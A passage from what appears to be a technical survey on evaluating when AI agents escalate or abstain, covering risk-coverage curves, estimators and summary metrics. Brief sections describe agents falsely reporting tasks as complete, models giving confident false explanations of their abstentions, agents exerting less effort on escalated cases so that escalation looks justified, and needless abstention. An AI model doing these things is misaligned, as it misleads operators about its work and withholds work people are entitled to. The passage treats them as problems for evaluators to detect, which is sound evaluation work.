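- *Positivity*: for every $X$, the system keeps the case with a probability of at least some $\varepsilon > 0$.

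Then

$$r_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g = 1, X]\,\big],$$

which means that the evaluator can find the failure rate on kept cases of each kind, then average those rates over all cases.

In one example, a classifier faces 100 cases, 50 easy and 50 hard. It answers all the easy cases correctly. It abstains on 40 of the hard ones and gets 8 of the other 10 right. That is 2 errors in 60 answers, so its selective risk is about 3%. But because it answered only one in five hard cases, each one it answered stands for five. The 2 errors therefore count as 10, and the full-coverage error is 10%.

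Choe and colleagues compare this classifier with a weaker one that abstains in the same pattern but gets only 60% of hard cases right, so its full-coverage error is 20%. An older measure, which gives credit for abstaining on cases the classifier would have got wrong, ranks the weaker one higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. The weaker classifier's abstentions are better justified, since it would have failed on 40% of them, compared with 20% for the stronger one. A buyer should still prefer the stronger classifier, so an evaluator has to decide whether to judge the abstentions or the system as a whole.

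In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the failure rate for each kind of case and has to estimate it. Choe and colleagues recommend a *doubly robust* estimator. In the notation here, if $\hat m(x)$ is the predicted failure rate for cases like $x$ and $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated chance that the system keeps them, it is

$$\hat r_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\hat m(x_i) + \frac{g_i}{\hat p(x_i)}\big(\ell_i - \hat m(x_i)\big)\right].$$

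The first term predicts the failure rate for every case. The second corrects those predictions using their errors on kept cases, with the most weight on kept cases of a kind the system usually escalates. Choe and colleagues simulated a comparison of two classifiers 1,000 times. With flexible prediction methods, the doubly robust 95% intervals missed the true difference in 5% of runs, as they should, while intervals from prediction alone missed it in 91%. Intervals from weighting alone missed it in 3% but were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. With simple linear predictions, the doubly robust intervals missed the true difference every time, so the estimator cannot make up for a poor model of how the system behaves.

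Both conditions are harder to meet for agents than for classifiers. A classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold never classifies the inputs that fall below it. Choe and colleagues point out that the score then can't be determined, because the classifier could do arbitrarily badly on those inputs and the data wouldn't show it. Similarly, if an agent always escalates disputed payments, the data can't show how well it would have handled them.

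Missing at random holds almost automatically for a classifier tested on fresh data, because it never sees the true label. An agent, however, learns things during the run. Suppose it escalates whenever a database search returns an error, and would have failed on those runs. If the search fails in one of two runs of the same case, both runs have the same $X$, but the agent keeps only the one where the search worked, so the kept runs understate its failure rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats a related problem in which a judge or other decision-maker knows things that are not in the record. In that setting, the data generally give only a range of possible values, and a single estimate requires conditions like the two above.

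Choe and colleagues propose a regulation that would require vendors to reveal the hidden answer in an agreed fraction of abstentions. They worry that handovers can be used to hide a system's failures. They cite a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that, by their account, found 16 incidents where the system returned control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

In a random audit, every escalated case still goes to a human, and the agent also tries a randomly chosen subset in a sandbox. Palomba and colleagues object that abstaining at random is impractical or unethical when a human expert takes the deferred cases. That is a fair objection to choosing at random who handles a patient, but it doesn't apply to this kind of audit.

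When a model is costly to run or has side effects, Palomba and colleagues use a *regression discontinuity design*. If the operator escalates every case whose score crosses a threshold, the cases just on either side should be nearly alike, so the evaluator can compare the human's accuracy just past the threshold with the model's accuracy just before it. The agent's failure rate on cases it only just kept likewise estimates its failure rate on cases it only just escalated.

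The design assumes that accuracy changes smoothly at the threshold. Nobody can verify this, but a pile-up of scores on one side of the threshold, or an equally large jump where there is no threshold, would be evidence against it. Most of the effects that Palomba and colleagues estimated in this way on real data were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small. The method also can't show how the agent would have done on cases far past the threshold, unless the operator has used different thresholds at different times. It needs a score for each case, so it can't be used with an agent that only outputs "escalate" or "proceed".

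### Abstention Inflation

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) used forced attempts to find out whether models abstain on questions they can answer. Their main test used 1,000 logic questions, half from FLD, a set of artificial formal problems, and half from FOLIO, which is written in ordinary language. Each question gave some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and every question had a definite answer. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, first with only "True" and "False" as options and then with "Unknown" added.

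Without an "Unknown" option, the models were right 79.4% of the time. With it, they chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of questions, and their accuracy over all questions fell by about 20 points. The share of "Unknown" answers ranged from 15% for Gemini on FOLIO to 69% for GPT on FLD. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on four sets of multiple-choice questions with four ordinary options. No model chose it on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set, and average accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

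Ling and colleagues call this behaviour *Abstention Inflation*. To test whether the word "Unknown" was responsible, they replaced it with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Abstention rates moved by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever it is called. But the prompt still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could reasonably take the odd word to mean "undetermined". The control shows that the label hardly matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of adding the option from the effect of mentioning "undetermined" in the prompt.

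They then continued each conversation that had ended in "Unknown" and required the model to choose "True" or "False". The models were right 66.1% of the time. Their 34% failure rate on these questions compares with 21% on all questions when "Unknown" was not available, and about 9% on the questions they chose to answer when it was. The models were therefore more likely to abstain on questions they would have got wrong. They also chose "Unknown" on 85% of a separate group of questions for which it was the correct answer. Still, about two in three abstentions in the main test were unneeded, in that the model gave the right answer when required to choose.

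Some of those right answers were luck, since guessing would get half the questions right. If a model either works out the answer or guesses, and $\alpha$ is the share it works out, then its accuracy is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/2$. An accuracy of 66.1% gives an $\alpha$ of about 32%, so the models had worked out the answers to only about a third of the questions they declined. The results also differ greatly between models. GPT-5.4-nano's abstentions on FLD look well aimed. When Ling and colleagues forced it to answer the questions it had declined, it was right only 52.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing, compared with about 76% on the questions it chose to answer. Ling and colleagues nevertheless call its abstention rate on FLD the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, as it abstained on 69% of the questions, more than the 62% it had answered correctly without the option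 to abstain.

The models' explanations of their own abstentions were unreliable. In a separate test, Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the question was too difficult or because it was objectively unanswerable. All of the questions had answers, but the models chose "unanswerable" for 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions, depending on the model and question set. An agent could give an operator a similarly confident and false explanation for escalating.

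Ling and colleagues suggest that the models often reach an answer and then override it at the end. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model they could inspect, the extra option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The effect was strongest after training on example conversations. The evidence that the overridden answers were correct is weaker. On questions where the models abstained, the written reasoning pointed to the right answer 41% of the time and the wrong one 37% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. The forced attempts are better evidence, but even their results may not apply to the public models of the same names. A partner company hosted the three main models on its own machines, and Ling and colleagues say these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

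### What can spoil a forced attempt

When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, their follow-up message also told the models to pay more attention and avoid mistakes, said that the question could be reasoned out, and gave them a second try. The rerun can be checked against the earlier run without "Unknown", which had a full-coverage error of 21%. If the extra option made no difference on the questions that the models still answered, that error implies that they had failed on about 42% of the questions they later declined. The rerun found 34%. The encouragement or the second try may explain the difference, and the lower figure makes more of the abstentions look unnecessary.

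Pressure can also make a model abstain more. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied the earlier turns of a conversation and found that, when the evidence was neutral, a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss, while a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered it by 32 points for Google's Gemma. The increase may have come from the request to confirm a claim as much as from the pressure, but either way an evaluator can't assume that demanding an answer leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. As a control, the evaluator can run the same forcing prompt on cases the agent originally kept. If the success rate on those cases changes, the prompt is affecting the agent's performance, and the estimate for escalated cases is probably off too.

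An agent may also try less hard at a case it has already escalated. A hasty attempt raises the measured failure rate and makes the escalation look warranted, as with the digit reader that submitted illegal characters for the images it rejected. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the number of steps and tool calls in forced attempts with those in ordinary attempts at similar cases. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* blocks the words the agent would use to abstain, which avoids changing the prompt but doesn't guarantee effort.

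The marking can go wrong too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that report a task as done when it isn't. On AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in personal apps, these false reports accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that gave an explicit signal of completion. Language models that judged success from the record of a run were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 at best. Evaluators should therefore mark a forced attempt by the state it leaves behind, such as whether the refund is in the database.

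Evaluators can't fairly test some escalated cases by making the agent attempt them. In the telecom tasks of *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), an agent may correctly find that a customer's SIM card is locked and pass the customer to a person because it can't unlock the card itself. An automated judge marked such a handover as a success in one evaluation and as a failure in another. A forced attempt would always fail, so evaluators could learn nothing from it about the agent's judgement. They should count such cases separately, as escalations that the agent's permissions require.

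Other actions are dangerous to test, such as sending a payment or changing a patient's medication. A sandbox can record that the agent would have sent the money, but not whether the recipient would have returned it or the bank would have stopped the transfer. The evaluator can instead stop the agent just before the irreversible step and have an expert judge the proposed action, which is again a comparison with a draft.

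## Reading from the curve whether escalations were warranted

Once forced attempts, drafts or an audit have supplied outcomes for the escalated cases, an evaluator can draw the curve to full coverage. An agent that rarely fails has a low curve however badly it chooses what to escalate, so the curve's height alone is not very informative. It helps to compare the curve with one for random escalation and one for the best possible choice of escalations.

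### The flat line and the oracle curve

Suppose an agent would fail on a share $r_1$ of all cases and escalates at random. The cases it keeps are a random sample, so on average it fails on a share $r_1$ of them at any coverage, and its curve is a flat line at the full-coverage error. A real curve below this line means that the agent is more likely to escalate cases it would have failed than cases it would have got right, and a curve above the line means the opposite.

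The *oracle curve* belongs to an imaginary agent that fails on exactly the same cases but escalates every failure before any success. As long as it escalates at least a share $r_1$ of the cases, it keeps no failures, so its selective risk is zero up to a coverage of $1 - r_1$. To go further it has to keep some failures. At coverage $c$ it keeps $cN$ cases, and since only $(1-r_1)N$ successes exist, the other $(c - 1 + r_1)N$ must be failures. Hence

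$$r_{\text{oracle}}(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le 1 - r_1,\\[4pt] \dfrac{c - 1 + r_1}{c} & \text{if } c > 1 - r_1. \end{cases}$$

If the error at full coverage is 20%, the oracle's selective risk is zero up to 80% coverage and 11.1% at 90%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance between the actual curve and the oracle curve the *selective classification gap*.

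The clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues show how far real agents are from the flat line and the oracle curve. On the half of the cases it was most confident about, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a selective risk of 16.3%, compared with 27.5% on its flat line and zero on its oracle curve. Escalating by confidence therefore achieved about 41% of the reduction in risk that perfect escalation would have achieved over random escalation. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had a selective risk of 20.8% and a flat line at 27.2%, the figure was 24%. Accuracy did not predict this ability, as its correlation with AUROC across the 16 systems was −0.12.

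### The failure rate of the escalated cases

Solving the equation $r_1 = c\,r + (1-c)\,q$ from the first section for the escalated-set failure rate gives

$$q = \frac{r_1 - c\,r}{1 - c} .$$

*CURA* (2026), which predicts when agents that operate a computer will fail, reports enough numbers to try this. It set aside the riskiest 20% of runs, which contained 52% of all failures. The agent fully solved 88.2% of the remaining runs, so failures among them made up $0.8 \times 11.8\% = 9.4\%$ of all runs. These were the other 48% of failures, so the full-coverage error was about 19.7%. The formula then gives a failure rate of about 51% among the runs set aside, about two and a half times the overall rate.

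Like two of the insurance agents in the first section, GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus had similar selective risks at the same coverage but different values of $q$. At 50% coverage in the clinical audits, selective risk was 20.8% for GPT-5.4 and 20.2% for Qwen. But Qwen would have been wrong on 33.6% of all cases, compared with 27.2% for GPT-5.4. The failure rate on the less confident half was therefore 47% for Qwen and 34% for GPT-5.4. Reviewers would find more to correct in Qwen's escalations, partly because Qwen made more mistakes overall.

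$q$ can be low even when the agent chooses well which cases to escalate. If an agent would fail on 20% of all cases and escalates 60% of all cases, $q$ cannot be above 33%, even if the agent escalates every failure. Small errors in the inputs can change $q$ a lot when the agent escalates few cases. If it escalates 10% of cases, an error of one percentage point in $r_1$ changes $q$ by ten points. A calculated $q$ below zero or above 100% means that the inputs are inconsistent, perhaps because the evaluator measured full-coverage error on different cases or because removing the option to escalate changed how the agent worked.

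### The slope of joint risk

The failure rate $q$ is an average over everything the agent escalated. To judge whether it escalated too much, we need the failure rate of the cases it only just escalated, which is easier to see on a plot of *joint risk* against coverage. Joint risk, $J = c\,r$, is the number of errors on kept cases divided by the number of all cases. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call it generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They explain that selective risk is the relevant measure for a patient whose case the system has already accepted, because it is the chance that the accepted answer is wrong. Joint risk is the chance that any incoming case will end as an undetected failure. Moving the threshold doesn't change the total number of cases, so joint risk changes only when the number of errors on kept cases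 changes.

Suppose that the agent keeps one more case, the one at rank $k$. Coverage rises by $1/N$ and joint risk by $\ell_{(k)}/N$, so the slope of the plot at that point is $\ell_{(k)}$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Over a group of neighbouring cases, the slope is the group's failure rate. On a smooth curve it is

$$\frac{dJ}{dc} = r + c\,\frac{dr}{dc} ,$$

so wherever selective risk is rising, the marginal case fails more often than the average kept case. The averages are slopes too. A straight line from the origin to the agent's point has slope $r$, and a line from that point to the right-hand end of the curve has slope $q$. Random escalation gives a straight line from the origin with slope $r_1$, and the oracle gives a line that is flat up to $1-r_1$ and then climbs with slope 1.

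Now let $b$ be the *break-even failure rate*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If we count in reviews and assume for now that reviewers are always right, the average cost per case is

$$(1 - c) + \frac{J}{b} .$$

Keeping one more case saves one review and adds expected harm from errors, measured in reviews, equal to the slope divided by $b$. The agent should therefore escalate cases where the slope exceeds $b$. If an error is as bad as four reviews, $b$ is 25%, and the agent should escalate any case it has more than a 25% chance of getting wrong.

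*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) restates the result from Chow's 1970 paper that underlies this rule: the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. The paper applies it to quantum measurements, but the argument is general. The cases that cross the threshold when it moves slightly all have about the same chance of error, so that chance determines how many errors the move prevents. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju express the rule as a minimum chance of success, $1-b$, which is 75% when an error costs four reviews. In Combes and Ferrie's analysis, there are conditions under which rejection is never worthwhile. An agent choosing between two equally likely answers can keep its chance of failure to 50% by guessing, so it should guess if an error costs less than two reviews.

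With a small number of cases the plot is a staircase, and the operator can't tell where to stop from individual slopes of 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to draw a chain of straight lines along the bottom of the staircase, each steeper than the one before. In the earlier ten-task example, with failures at ranks 5, 8 and 10, the chain has slope 0 over ranks 1 to 4, one third over ranks 5 to 7, one half over ranks 8 and 9, and 1 at rank 10. With a break-even rate of 25%, the agent should keep four tasks and escalate six, which takes six reviews. Keeping seven would take three reviews and allow one error, which counts as four reviews, for a total of seven. If an error counted as only two and a half reviews, the break-even rate would be 40% and keeping seven would be best, with a total of 5.5 reviews.

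### Agents A, B and C

Suppose three agents each receive the same 100 tasks and would fail on the same 20 if they attempted all 100. One error is as bad as four reviews.

| Agent | Tasks escalated | Escalated tasks it would fail | Errors on kept tasks | Selective risk | Total cost in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 15 (50%) | 5 of 70 | 7.1% | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| B | 30 | 6 (20%) | 14 of 70 | 20% | 56 + 30 = 86 |
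| C | 60 | 18 (30%) | 2 of 40 | 5% | 8 + 60 = 68 |
| Never escalates | 0 | none | 20 of 100 | 20% | 80 + 0 = 80 |

C has the lowest selective risk, but its total loss, measured in reviews, is 18 higher than A's. It escalates 30 more tasks than A, which adds 30 reviews, and makes only 3 fewer errors, which offsets the equivalent of 12.

The average failure rate of C's escalations does not show this. Escalating a case instead of keeping it saves $q/b - 1$ reviews on average. For C that is $30/25 - 1 = 0.2$ reviews on each of 60 tasks, so its total is 12 reviews below that of never escalating. C's escalations are therefore worthwhile as a set, but if C ranks tasks in the same order as A, the 30 tasks it escalates beyond A's have a failure rate of only 10%, well below the break-even rate. Selective risk does not show this 10% rate either, since it rises only from 5% to 7.1% between 40% and 70%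 coverage.

B saves nothing by escalating. The tasks it escalates fail at the same rate as all tasks, so its point is on the flat line, and its cost of 86 is a weighted average of the costs of escalating nothing (80) and escalating everything (100). Escalating at random can never cost less than the better of those two policies, whatever the cost of an error.

A is better than B however serious an error is, because both have the same coverage and A makes fewer errors. C is better than A only if avoiding one error is worth more than ten reviews. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) says that a measure should be able to compare mechanisms that reject different fractions of cases when one outperforms the other. To compare A and C, the evaluator has to state how many reviews avoiding an error is worth, or compare the agents at the same coverage.

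*R2V Agent* (2026) reports a real case similar to C, except that a small language model escalates to a larger one instead of to a person. On one benchmark, a router based on a simple heuristic escalated 99.9% of the time and reached a success rate of 98.4%. The trained router escalated 41.7% of the time and reached 98.2%. Choosing by success rate alone would favor the heuristic router, which escalated more than twice as often for a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

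### Ranking faults and threshold faults

B has a *ranking fault*, meaning it escalates the wrong tasks. If its ordering is random throughout, escalating more or fewer tasks will not bring its cost below 80.

If C ranks tasks as A does, it has a *threshold fault*. Its ordering is good but it escalates too many tasks, and an operator could cut its cost from 68 to 50 by raising its coverage from 40% to 70%. An agent can also escalate too few. Suppose that an agent with A's ordering escalated only the 10 riskiest tasks, 8 of which it would fail. It would make 12 errors on the rest and cost 58. The next 20 tasks in its ordering would contain 7 failures, a rate of 35%, which is above the break-even rate, so it should have escalated those as well. An evaluator therefore needs to check both sides of the threshold. If the threshold is correct, the cases the agent only just escalated fail at least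 as often as the break-even rate, and the cases it only just kept fail no more often than that.

We had to assume that C ranks tasks as A does, because its decisions alone do not show how it ranks the 60 tasks it escalated. If the 18 failures were spread evenly among them, each of those tasks would have a 30% chance of failure and would be worth escalating. Escalating only a random 30 of the 60 would leave 11 errors and cost 74. In that case, C's threshold would be right but its ranking would be poor. To tell which explanation is correct, the evaluator needs a score for each case, repeated runs, or results at a second threshold.

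*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, offers a way to separate the faults from a single point at the price of an assumption. Let $H$ be the share of would-be failures that the agent escalates and $A$ the share of would-be successes that it escalates. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(A), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(A)\big],$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The *sensitivity* $d'$ measures how well the agent separates failures from successes, and a higher criterion means that it escalates less readily. The assumption is that the agent's internal evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for failures and one for successes. Agent A has a sensitivity of 1.56 and a criterion of 0.11. B has a sensitivity of zero. C has 1.22 and −0.67, so on this model it separates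 tasks a little less well than A and escalates much more readily. Small samples make such estimates fragile. If C had escalated 19 of the 20 failures instead of 18, with the same number of successes, it would have matched A's sensitivity.

Models differ in both sensitivity and criterion. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where one task in each pair was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop, such as conflicting evidence. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 2.06 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had nearly the same sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73) but different criteria (0.47 and 0.01). GPT-5.5 stopped correctly on 61% of the tasks that contained a reason to stop and acted correctly on 87% of the safe ones, compared with 79% and 76% for Opus. These results show that one model can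 be more cautious than another without being better at telling the two kinds of task apart. However, they measure whether a model recognises a reason to stop, which is not quite the same as whether it would fail.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and measured each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. If one error is as bad as four reviews, the right threshold is 75%, so GPT-5-mini would escalate too little and GPT-5-nano too much. A model's apparent estimate of its own accuracy was largely unrelated to its threshold.

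### Repairing a threshold

A bad threshold is usually easier to fix than a bad ranking. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) describes an example involving Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev chose from a menu of answers to an arithmetic problem, it rejected only 7% of the menus that lacked the right answer, even though its scores separated those menus well from the others. The researchers chose a new threshold using one set of cases and tested it on another. Correct rejections rose to 79%, while accuracy on menus that contained the answer fell only from 99% to 97%.

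Instructions can also move a threshold, but an instruction that helps one model can hurt another. Liu and colleagues added a strict policy to the prompt, telling models to check that a request was clear, consistent and achievable before acting. The share of pairs that Google's Gemini 3 Flash got entirely right rose from 40% to 63%. Its sensitivity also rose, from 1.49 to 1.90, so part of the gain came from better discrimination. For Opus 4.7, which was already fairly cautious, the share fell from 59% to 51%. Its sensitivity hardly changed, but it declined 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%.

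Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, moved the model's own threshold, or criterion. They shifted its internal activations to make it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the shifted copy. In four models, this changed the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready. Training on correct answers instead raised sensitivity and moved the criterion.

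Sometimes the operator can't put the threshold in the right place. In the clinical audits, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.68. But to meet a 76% reliability target, Qwen needed clinicians to review 61.9% of cases, while MiniMax needed only 33.9%. Chatrath and colleagues trace this to ties in Qwen's stated confidence. The nearest usable cut-off gave a reliability of 87.4%, so the hospital would be using extra clinician review to exceed its target by 11 points.

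### Where the gap to the oracle comes from

A's curve is well below the flat line but still above the oracle curve. An oracle would escalate exactly the 20 failures and cost 20 reviews, whereas A costs 50. To see how much of such a gap better ranking could close, let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent fails on case $i$, given what anyone could know when it decides whether to escalate. Let $K$ be the set of cases that the agent keeps at coverage $c$, and $K^*$ the set of the same size with the lowest failure probabilities. Writing $\bar p$ for the average probability over a set, the expected gap at that coverage is

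$$r(c) - r_{\text{oracle}}(c) = \underbrace{\bar p(K) - \bar p(K^*)}_{\text{ranking error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar p(K^*) - r_{\text{oracle}}(c)}_{\text{unpredictability}} .$$

The ranking error is the price of keeping the wrong cases. Unpredictability would remain even if the agent ordered the cases perfectly by risk.

Rabanser and Papernot use the same ranking term and attribute the rest of the gap to several causes:

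- *Noise* arises when the input does not determine the right answer, as with a blurred photograph or a customer request that fits two policies.
- *Model limits* are mistakes on inputs that a more capable model would get right.
- *Sampling error* comes from measuring the curve on a finite number of cases, and shrinks roughly with the square root of that number.
- A remaining term covers imperfect training and *distribution shift*, in which the cases in use differ from those in training.

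In their experiments with image classifiers, the gap was larger when the labels were noisier or the network was weaker. It also grew as they corrupted the test images more heavily.

They present the sum of these terms as an upper bound on the gap, but under the published formulas the sum can be smaller than the gap. For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" to every input when the right answer is "yes" one time in ten. At low coverage its gap is 90 percentage points. The noise term is 10 points, and the ranking term is zero because all inputs are equally risky. The term for model limits is also zero, because its formula compares the classifier's chance of being right with the chance that the answer is "yes", and here these are the same. The terms are still useful for finding causes of the gap, but an evaluator shouldn't treat them as shares that add up to it.

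Model limits also need care when we apply the list to agents. The oracle curve already accounts for the number of failures, so a weak agent that knows exactly which tasks are beyond it would have no gap. In practice, weak models often fail on tasks they mistake for easy ones, which makes it hard to separate their limits from their ranking errors. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this interaction.

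### Why rescaling confidence does not reorder cases

*Calibration*, a common remedy for overconfidence, adjusts an agent's stated confidence to match how often the agent is right. This usually preserves the order of the scores, and the curve depends only on that order. If an agent is right on 60% of the cases where it states 80% and on 75% of those where it states 90%, calibration replaces 80% with 60% and 90% with 75%, and the second group still ranks above the first.

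Such an adjustment can still fix a threshold fault. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent which overstates its chance of success by a fixed amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. If it overstates by 10 points, a cut-off of 75% escalates only cases whose true chance of success is below 65%. Correcting the overstatement restores the operator's intended cut-off and moves the agent along its curve to a better point.

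The most common calibration method for classifiers, *temperature scaling*, can change how cases rank by confidence, though usually only slightly. It sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities together, and the effect on the top answer depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. Suppose a model gives the options in one case 60%, 40% and 0%, and in another 58%, 21% and 21%. A temperature of one half squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The top answers become 69% and 79%, so the second case now ranks above the first. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on a set of photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration markedly but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because the networks' disagreements supplied new information about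 which answers were doubtful.

### When the same task sometimes succeeds

An agent may fail a task in one run and complete it in the next. The oracle curve above uses the outcome of a single run, which an agent can't know in advance. The fair benchmark for an agent that decides before it starts ranks tasks by their probability of failure. Rabanser and Papernot also define their oracle by this ranking, but they note that the formula for its curve assumes there is no noise.

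Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and fails half the time on the other 40. Its full-coverage error is 20%, so the usual oracle curve stays at zero up to 80% coverage. Ranking tasks by their probability of success is the best possible ordering before the run, but it keeps risk at zero only up to 60% coverage. At 80% coverage, the agent has to keep 20 of the uncertain tasks and will fail on about 10 of them, a selective risk of 12.5%.

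The example also shows that an escalation can be warranted even when the agent would have succeeded at the task. With a break-even rate of 25%, the agent should hand over all 40 uncertain tasks, for a total loss equal to 40 reviews, compared with 80 if it kept everything. If forced to attempt those 40 tasks, it would succeed on about 20, but each had a 50% chance of failure when the agent made its decision.

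To estimate this benchmark, an evaluator can run each task several times, rank the tasks by how often they failed in some of the runs, and measure risk on the other runs. Using the same runs for both steps would make the ranking look more predictive than it is, because some failures happen by chance. If every task had the same 20% chance of failure, a ranking based on one run would match the oracle perfectly on that run and fall back to the flat line on the next. The limit is also less strict for an agent that finishes its attempt before deciding whether to hand over, because a failed test or an error message may reveal that the run went wrong.

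## Single-number summaries and sampling error

The risk–coverage curves of two agents often cross, making it hard to say which agent is better, so most published tests reduce each curve to a single number. Five such numbers are common, and they are useful for different questions about escalation. Risk at a fixed coverage can be calculated from the outcomes of only the cases kept at that coverage, while calculating the other four requires an outcome for every case, including the escalated ones.

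### Five summaries of one curve

The ten-task example, with failures at ranks 5, 8 and 10, is small enough to work through by hand.

*Risk at a fixed coverage* is the height of the curve at a coverage the evaluator chooses. At 70% coverage the agent keeps seven tasks and fails one of them, so its risk is 14.3%.

The *area under the risk–coverage curve*, or AURC, is the average of the selective risks at all coverages:

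$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_{(k)} .$$

The ten selective risks add up to 1.282, so AURC is 0.128. Random escalation would give 0.30 on average, the same as the full-coverage error.

*Excess AURC* is the AURC minus the area under the oracle curve. An oracle would put the three failures at ranks 8, 9 and 10, for an area of 0.065, which leaves an excess of 0.063. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also compare the curve with random rejection. On a scale where the oracle scores 0 and random escalation scores 1, the ten-task agent scores 0.27.

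The *area under the joint-risk curve* does the same for errors as a share of all cases. Its usual abbreviation is AUGRC, from the term generalized risk. If $J_{(k)}$ is the number of failures among the top $k$ cases divided by $N$, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J_{(k)} .$$

The joint risks are 0 for the first four tasks, 0.1 for the next three, 0.2 for the next two and 0.3 for the last. They add up to 1.0, so AUGRC is 0.10.

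*Failure-detection AUROC* is the share of success–failure pairs in which the success ranks higher. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. The failure at rank 5 has four successes above it, the one at rank 8 has six, and the one at rank 10 has all seven, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

Traub and colleagues, who proposed AUGRC, derive a formula that connects it to AUROC and accuracy (acc):

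$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2 .$$

For the ten tasks, the formula gives $0.19 \times 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.085$, not 0.10. The values differ because the formula describes a smooth curve, while the sum approximates it with steps, each as high as the curve at the step's right-hand end. The difference is $r_1/(2N)$, which is 0.015 here and would be 0.00015 with 1,000 tasks. The formula also implies that agents with the same accuracy always rank the same on AUGRC as on AUROC, so for them AUROC adds nothing to AUGRC.

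| Summary | Ten-task value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at 70% coverage | 14.3% | If the agent escalates 30% of cases, how often does it fail on the rest? |
| AURC | 0.128 | How often does it fail on the cases it keeps, averaged over every possible escalation rate? |
| Excess AURC | 0.063 | How much lower would that average be if it escalated every failure first? |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | What share of all cases end as undetected failures, averaged in the same way? |
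| Failure-detection AUROC | 0.81 | Given one task it would fail and one it would complete, how often does it rank the failure closer to escalation? |

### AUROC without accuracy

AUROC measures only the ordering, so it can improve while the agent gets worse. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* with an image classifier tested on 10,000 photographs. They made worse versions by turning its least confident correct answers into errors. With 300 extra errors, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. AURC correctly got worse, by 38%, which is why they recommended it. AUGRC would also have worsened, rising from 0.0039 to 0.0043 according to its formula.

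A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the agent can reach a useful operating point. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small language models on diagnosing rare diseases. For the rarest diseases, the models' first suggestion was right at most 4.6% of the time. So if a model answers only a tenth of these cases, at most 46% of its answers can be right, even if its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. One model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on these diseases, but the model still could not reach a target of 50% accuracy at that coverage.

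### The dispute over AURC

Traub and colleagues argued in 2024 that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident failures. A failure at rank $k$ raises selective risk at every coverage from $k/N$ upwards, and it raises it most where the agent keeps few cases. It therefore adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=k}^{N}\frac{1}{t} \quad\text{to AURC, but}\quad \frac{N-k+1}{N^2} \quad\text{to AUGRC.}$$

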